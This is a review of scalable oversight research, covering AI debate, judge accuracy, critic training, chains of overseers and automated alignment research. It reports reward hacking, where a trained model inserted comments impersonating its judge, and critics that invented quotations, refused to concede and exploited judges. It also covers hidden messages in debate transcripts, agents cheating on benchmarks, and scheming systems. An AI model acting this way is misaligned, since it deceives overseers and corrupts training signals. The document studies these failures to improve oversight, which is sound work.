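This result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also assumes that someone can write the judge's reasoning as a list of explicit steps, and that she never misjudges the one she checks. Few people could list the steps behind their opinion of a research plan. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A judge can read "step 48,212 is wrong" in a second and then need a day to understand the step.

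### What if the systems have learned things that people haven't?

Most of this theory treats AI systems as having more computing power than their judges. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the AI systems' advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an extremely hard computational problem, but they suggest that such a system succeeds because it has learned regularities in the cases that nature produces, not because it can solve every possible case.

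A judge can check a step in a calculation more easily than a learned association. Suppose a system has learned from millions of scans that a faint pattern often precedes a disease. A doctor can't confirm this by looking at one scan, even if the debaters break the claim into smaller ones. She would need patient records, and the debaters would need a way to show her relevant ones without misrepresenting the rest. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can reveal the coin.

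Lechner and colleagues also object that earlier work mostly leaves out how the debaters learn. Even if a winning strategy exists, the debaters may never learn it in training. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept as proof. They answer a series of questions, argue about each answer and see the judge's verdict but not the correct answer.

Under these conditions, a few bad verdicts can do a lot of damage. In one example, the correct answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, and the debaters have to work out which. Each debater has two possible arguments, and for every question, one of the four combinations misleads the judge. The debaters don't know which one. If the judge makes no other mistakes, debaters who cooperate can expect to give fewer than nine wrong answers, however many questions they face.

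Now suppose that a third of the verdicts are wrong regardless of the arguments. A quarter of the rest are also wrong, so half of all verdicts are wrong and the debaters learn nothing from them. Over 300 questions, these 100 misjudged rounds lead to at least 150 wrong answers on average.

The general result is worse. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best non-random learner can't avoid when the judge is reliable. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for some problems, k misjudged rounds force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. If d is 10 and the judge gets 100 of 10,000 rounds wrong, the debaters could give roughly 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary learning, where the learner is shown the correct answer after each attempt, corrupting 100 of those answers is less harmful, because a learner can keep the extra mistakes to slightly more than 100 over a long enough run.

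These are worst cases, and real problems may be easier. Lechner and colleagues also describe a method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. But their results give reason to doubt that a judge who is nearly always right will produce a system that is nearly always right.

They also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In another of their examples, opposing debaters could get half of all questions wrong, while cooperating ones would make at most one mistake. This assumes that the cooperating debaters want to find the truth, which developers can't take for granted. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both systems for honesty and warned that the systems could agree on consistent-sounding lies. Cooperation may teach a well-meaning system faster, but it removes the opponent that is supposed to catch lies.

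### Winning with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be left with an impression that one of the systems chose to give her. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can prove that it is by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, though nobody asked about the cause. Everything she says may be true, and her opponent, Bob, has no reason to object if he agrees that the bridge is unsafe.

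Their mathematical result is narrower than this example. They show that Alice can hide a yes-or-no message in the doubly-efficient protocol by slightly raising or lowering the probabilities she reports. Small enough changes barely affect her chance of winning, but the information accumulates over many steps. With the protocol's constants, each change would have to be less than about 0.04 percentage points, so a transcript might need millions of steps to reveal much. The proof does not show that a person reading the transcript would notice the message or believe something false.

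They partly address this by letting Bob object when Alice's estimates are biased in the same direction over many steps, even if each estimate is close enough to pass on its own. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step, though the judge has to do more work. This would catch a system that keeps shading its probabilities, but it wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention, because the check compares her estimates with human judgements and has no standard for a fair selection of evidence.

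## What happens when debate is tried with real judges?

The theory of debate assumes a judge who rules correctly on small claims. Real judges have opinions before the debate starts, and they can mistake a confident argument for a good one. Since 2022, researchers have tested debate on people and on AI models standing in for people. Debate improved only some judges' verdicts, and in the main recent test on people, the judges' final verdicts were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

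### Early tests with hidden texts

Most of the early experiments used reading comprehension. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage that only the debaters could read in full.

Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people choose better answers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive.

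These gains depended partly on the hidden passage. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge a fact she could not otherwise learn, and the opponent can quote whatever the first debater left out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on maths, coding and logic problems without hiding any information from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the questions on their own.

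Rebuttals may have contributed little to the early gains. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters trained by arguing against copies of themselves. This training made judges 4 percentage points more accurate, although it rewarded only winning. Training consultants produced no similar improvement. But judges did almost as well when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than hearing them respond to each other.

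### Correcting false beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without using a hidden text. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three turns of up to 100 words each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again, without looking anything up.

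One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Anyone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more plausible.

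The researchers asked about these general beliefs first. They kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, dropping some responses at random where necessary, but didn't seek out misinformed people. Because nearly half the judges started from a belief that favoured the wrong answer, their average accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing. The table covers the 92 of the study's 507 participants who judged on their own and answered the question being debated.

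| General belief at the start | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four did the reverse. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons the study made.

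The final score is less impressive. The group got 53 of 92 answers right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate undid much of a shared mistake but didn't make the judges reliable, and people who had started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right. If these verdicts had been used as training data, 42% of them would have rewarded the false statement.

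Another 80 people questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for one statement. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The model defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so a judge who always believed it would have scored about 50%. These judges still became more confident, by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for those who read a debate. Chance could explain the difference in the two groups' final accuracy, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference in how much they improved.

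Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and group-discussion conditions, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts. Raising the threshold to 85 would keep 28% of the verdicts and add only one percentage point of accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether people had learned something about the wider topic. Another 89 participants read a debate about one fact, such as the 1970s ban, and answered a question about a different one, such as an aircraft accident in 2000. They were right 58% of the time, which again wasn't clearly better than guessing.

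Although this experiment had no hidden text, the debaters knew things that the judges didn't. In the supersonic debate, one debater mentioned that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. A judge who learns this doesn't need to follow a difficult argument to see which statement is more likely. The results are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar facts than about reasoning that people can't follow. Also, no outside experts verified the statements.

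### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that diverse juries could make it harder for dishonest debaters to exploit a judge's systematic errors. Carro and colleagues tested panels by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met, and combining their existing answers.

Under a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each member's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting produced 47 correct verdicts instead of 45, a difference too small to show that it is the better rule.

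Voting itself seems to have helped about as much as expected. In the experiments that supplied the panel members, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote of three independent people with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time.

The panels also did worse when most members shared a mistake, as crowds usually do. With confidence weighting, panels were right 86% of the time after the debate if most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44% of the time if most had started with a false one.

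Discussion didn't make judges more accurate. In a separate condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Some people corrected their answers, but about as many abandoned correct ones.

### Can rhetoric change the verdict?

A debater with a weak case can also win votes by how it presents that case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this using four detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both set the scene, made their case and gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story.

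The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies, or rearranging information to influence the judge's first impression. Each of 369 people read one original or rewritten debate and received a bonus if they named the real culprit.

The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides would otherwise win equally often, a side that used one of these techniques would win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was accusing the right person. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for extra length, but none was statistically significant alone, since only a fraction of the participants saw each technique.

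The experiment may overstate what rhetoric could achieve in a real debate, because one side's speeches were rewritten while the opponent's stayed the same. The opponent therefore never pointed out a new fallacy or explained the jargon, which a debater trained to win would have reason to do. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But training would similarly favour whatever worked, and would try far more variations.

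People who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it (48% compared with 63% for everyone else). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have found fault with the side they had already rejected.

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout the study, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may just have been easier than the other two.

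One possible remedy is to ask judges to look for physical evidence. Among the 242 people who gave their reasons, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues did not test this remedy.

### When do AI judges benefit?

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models that perform worse than Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

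They also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs before reading a debate, again with mixed results. They told these judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. The judges' answers may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how they change their minds.

Panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs tended to follow the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the only judge with the wrong answer. Requiring a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

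Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their version of debate, one model solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the first model defends its own solution without a critic, so it never has to argue for an answer it didn't choose.

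They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The table shows how debate changed this score compared with consultancy, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

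| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

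In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge. The judges in those two pairings also did less checking once they had a critic, and tended to summarise its opinion instead of testing it.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, lowering their false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole improvement, and removing the rebuttals changed no more than 6% of verdicts.

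These results come from only five pairings, and the two conditions for success always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

The judges who benefited scored within three points of the critic, in effect by relying on its ability to recognise mistakes. This works well when the critic gives its honest opinion, and these critics had little reason not to. A critic that has learned to win by any means might be less helpful.

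### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose having AI systems work together instead of debating. Two models that disagree look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a premise or a step in a calculation. They have up to five turns, and in each turn either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer. In the debate condition, both models had to defend their original answers throughout.

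The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. They chose only questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The table gives averages for two pairs of models and two weaker AI judges.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
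| Following the more accurate consultant | 64.6% |

Debate was much better than leaving the judge to answer alone, but choosing one of the two models at random would have been right 50% of the time. Disagreement resolution still did slightly worse than always following the more accurate model. That requires knowing which model is more accurate, but developers often have some idea from earlier tests.

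The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%, which mostly reflects how often the two models agreed on the right answer. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If they weren't, a judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer would offer almost no protection against wrong ones.

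The advantage over debate also varied, averaging 21 points with one pair of models and 4 with the other. When the researchers used stronger judges with the second pair, debate did slightly better.

### Why do the results differ?

Differences in what judges already know seem to explain part of the disagreement. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study knew little about the topics, so even a short debate could tell them something useful. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct beliefs that a persuasive false argument could overturn. Hiding a passage from AI judges, as the early studies did, gives them new information to learn from the debate.

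The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Carro and colleagues note that in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. Debate might then work best when the gap is moderate. This would fit the poor results of Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to Opus 4.5, and of the small open models, which are far behind it. But people improved, even though they were presumably the furthest behind on these topics.

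The choice of comparison also affects how good debate looks. Elasky and colleagues set a tougher test than Carro and colleagues by letting the consultant defend its own solution instead of an assigned answer. Jiang and colleagues' questions were hard for a different reason, which is that each had already misled one of the two models.

None of these 2026 experiments rewarded the debaters for winning. The models followed instructions to argue and learned nothing from the verdicts. Training with debate could make models better critics, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge.

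### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style maths problems. The model acts as both the solver, which writes a solution, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

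Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model being trained started out slightly worse than the judge but soon became better, so the experiment is a small-scale version of a person supervising a system that becomes more capable than she is. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

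They also trained the model without a critic and, as an upper bound, with verifiable rewards. The table gives each version's highest accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, but the gap was less than five points wide. The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether its answers were correct. With a critic, that relationship stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

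The judge hacking was often blatant. Without a critic, the model learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial.

The critic prevented most of this but developed problems of its own. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding lowered its reward. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

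Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Once the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, training no longer rewards the solver for getting the answer right. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with penalties for exceeding them, kept the contest balanced. The researchers think that without these limits, training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in 100 words.

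They then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with one critique. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rebuttals made no difference. Their critics weren't learning to deceive the judge, so there was probably less to rebut.

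Another test suggests that training with a critic didn't reach the ceiling because a critic can recognise a mistake without being able to persuade a weaker judge that it is there. The model learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it to do so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way, with less encouraging results. According to the DeepMind researchers, the solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve and judge most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from researchers with a competing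 experiment, and the two studies also used different models and training methods. The critics in DeepMind's own runs without word limits also exploited the judge, so the rules of the debate may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

Both training experiments used AI judges and maths problems with known answers. The DeepMind researchers warn that persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to recognise on questions without a clear answer. A human judge would probably notice a solution written to look like the judge's own verdict, but might still be swayed by a critic's needlessly long argument. Extra length had the largest estimated effect of the four techniques that Liu and colleagues tested on people, although that estimate, on its own, could be due to chance.

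## Can weaker AI systems carry human judgement up to stronger ones?

In DeepMind's training experiment with a critic, the judge stayed the same while the model it judged improved. In a chain of overseers, the judge would improve too. People would oversee an AI system slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trusted it, it would oversee a slightly more capable system, which would oversee the next. No overseer would oversee a system far more capable than itself, and people would directly judge only the first system.

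### Five links

Suppose a chain has five links, each with a 90% chance of preserving the standard people intended. If the links succeed or fail independently, the chain preserves it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To make the chain 90% reliable, each link would have to be about 98% reliable.

Auditing each new system would make the chain more reliable. If people caught half of the failures in time to fix them, each link would be 95% reliable and the whole chain 77%. The chain would be less reliable if each link were harder than the one before. If reliability started at 90% and fell by five percentage points per link, the chain's reliability would be 32%.

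The links could also share a cause of failure. If a single blind spot were the only cause and affected all five, they would fail together, and the chain would hold 90% of the time, as often as any one link. But later overseers could not catch an earlier one's mistake, because they would have the same blind spot, and an audit that relied on AI help might miss it too.

### When do small steps help?

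Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well AI models oversee one another in single steps, then calculated what a chain of such steps would achieve. They had models play games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from getting away with something. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is:

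P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in 11. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' responses. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

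The table gives the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and each game uses the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Social deduction | Work with others to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Code review | Notice a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
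| Simulated escape | Keep an AI system under a fictional company's control | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. Success generally fell further as the gap in ability widened. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge, which is encouraging. In the code game, greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer, but only because more capable models more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding it.

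Many small steps beat one large step when the overseer has an advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. In Engels and colleagues' model, the chance that every step succeeds is then:

| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
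|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | Under 0.01% |

With the overseer's advantage, dividing the gap into four steps makes each step much easier, but dividing it further adds more risk of failure than it removes. Without the advantage, even a tiny step succeeds no more than half the time, so extra steps make things worse. If the advantage were 1,200 points, four steps would succeed about 99% of the time. Developers would therefore gain more from finding tasks that favour the overseer than from adding steps.

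Nobody ran the chain itself. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that an opponent beaten in one game can be trusted as the overseer in the next step, but catching a hidden flaw in a program doesn't make the model that hid it trustworthy. The opponents were also told to misbehave, and a system whose training has given it a reason to deceive may behave differently.

Engels and colleagues add that developers may have to repeat the process. If each run had a 10% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding any such failure would fall below half by the seventh run.

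### Do AI overseers fail together?

Neighbouring systems in a chain would probably have a lot in common, especially if one developer built them from similar data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer to 82% of the questions. If they agree on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and, on questions with more than two options, whether they choose the same wrong answer.

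In one study, nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

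A teacher model also helps its student less when the two make the same mistakes. Across 12 pairs of models in weak-to-strong training, students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. Some of this improvement came from the teacher's knowledge rather than from drawing out what the student already knew. On questions that the teacher answered correctly but a student trained on correct answers got wrong, students trained on the teacher's labels got 42% right.

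Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They can't say why, and they tested only multiple-choice questions. If the trend holds for other tasks, keeping the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees small has a drawback that Engels and colleagues' model leaves out. A smaller gap makes the overseer stronger relative to the system, but may also mean that the two share more blind spots.

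Using a panel of judges at each link would help only if the judges made different mistakes. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried every panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. If three judges of about this accuracy had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time.

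This test may exaggerate how alike the judges were, because two members of the best panel came from the same model family. The program that determined the correct verdicts could also misread unusual number formats, which would make several judges look wrong at once. The judges' task was easier than overseeing a superhuman system, because they could see the correct answer to each question and overseers would not have that answer.

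Judges also varied in how firmly they kept to a standard. When Laddha and colleagues told them to be lenient, one Llama model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%, while a larger Qwen model's hardly changed. A chain needs overseers that hold their standard as the Qwen model did, because a system that can persuade its overseer to be lenient could pass the looser standard on to its successors.

### Can AI systems do the research that keeps their successors safe?

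Automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make their successors behave as people intend, is the closest thing to a working chain from weaker systems to stronger ones. Anthropic said in April 2026 that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each system works with human researchers to assess the next one. They estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the new system joins the team that assesses its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no system ever sabotages the research. They give four main reasons why people may miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

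- Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that tells the model it is being tested.
- Some arguments about superhuman systems may use concepts that people can't follow.
- AI systems that share training data and methods may produce research whose errors are more closely related than those of human researchers.

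The amount of research that AI systems can produce makes careful review harder still.

Related errors can mislead people even if every paper is sound on its own terms. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all rely on the same doubtful theory of how AI systems behave, they may together provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%.

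In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't safely wait for this if the mistake is deploying a scheming system. They also doubt that existing oversight methods such as debate would solve the problem, because these methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

Anthropic's results from August are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, prejudice and caving to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents searched the literature, wrote training methods, tested them on three to five benchmarks and shared their results. The researchers rejected methods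 that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. In every case, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Training on a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to others, so the results depended heavily on people choosing a varied set of benchmarks.

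The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. They also note that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards.

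The size of the agents' lead over the human researchers depends on whether one compares their average or best results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 runs, but the agents still drew on human knowledge. They started by reading published research, and 98% of their methods for stopping a model from giving in to users built on one existing technique.

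### Where the two positions meet

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and say their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their study first appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its agents had to improve scores on tests that people had chosen, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about how to decide whether good scores mean a system is safe.

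Benchmark scores alone may not show which method to prefer. When Chen and colleagues required agents to propose more novel methods, these did at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. But in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method for reducing power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the novel method for stopping a model from giving in to users did worse.

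A monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the agents themselves wouldn't recognise. Some of the agents that Wen and colleagues set to work on weak-to-strong training also cheated. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to evade detection could manipulate the tests or cherry-pick its results.

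They also tested one real step in a chain of weaker models training stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general ability (158 against 156). The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

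This is good evidence that a slightly weaker system can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but weaker evidence that it can preserve a standard. People had specified the failures in advance, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same kind of test used to measure its success. Nobody asked the new model to oversee a successor, so the experiment doesn't show whether small departures from the standard would shrink or grow over a chain of successors.

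### What do AI laboratories do?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) stated in passing that there was no documented case of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories don't publish everything about how they train their models, so undocumented use is possible.

The published trials are consistent with the claim. Anthropic trained the released version of Opus 4.8 in its usual way. Neither Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4 nor OpenAI's work on CriticGPT shows a developer regularly using weaker AI systems to carry human judgement up to stronger ones.

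The claim's plausibility depends largely on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol. It is more plausible for debate, amplification and chains of overseers than for every use of AI feedback, including RLAIF, which already relies on AI judges.

AI laboratories say that AI systems perform and review a growing share of their work. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person can approve the work without understanding everything that Claude did.

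Some staff describe even less human review. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says the company is at a stage where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, wrote that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier, but staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. A copy of the same model is about the least independent reviewer possible. Both are individual accounts and may not describe whole companies.

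Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, work on that piece stops until they can. Sampling would let a few auditors cover a large organisation, and the prospect of an audit might encourage staff to read more of what they approve. Audits would also slow research, and a laboratory that adopted them alone could fall behind its competitors. If a piece of research were too difficult for anyone to understand, an audit could only confirm this.

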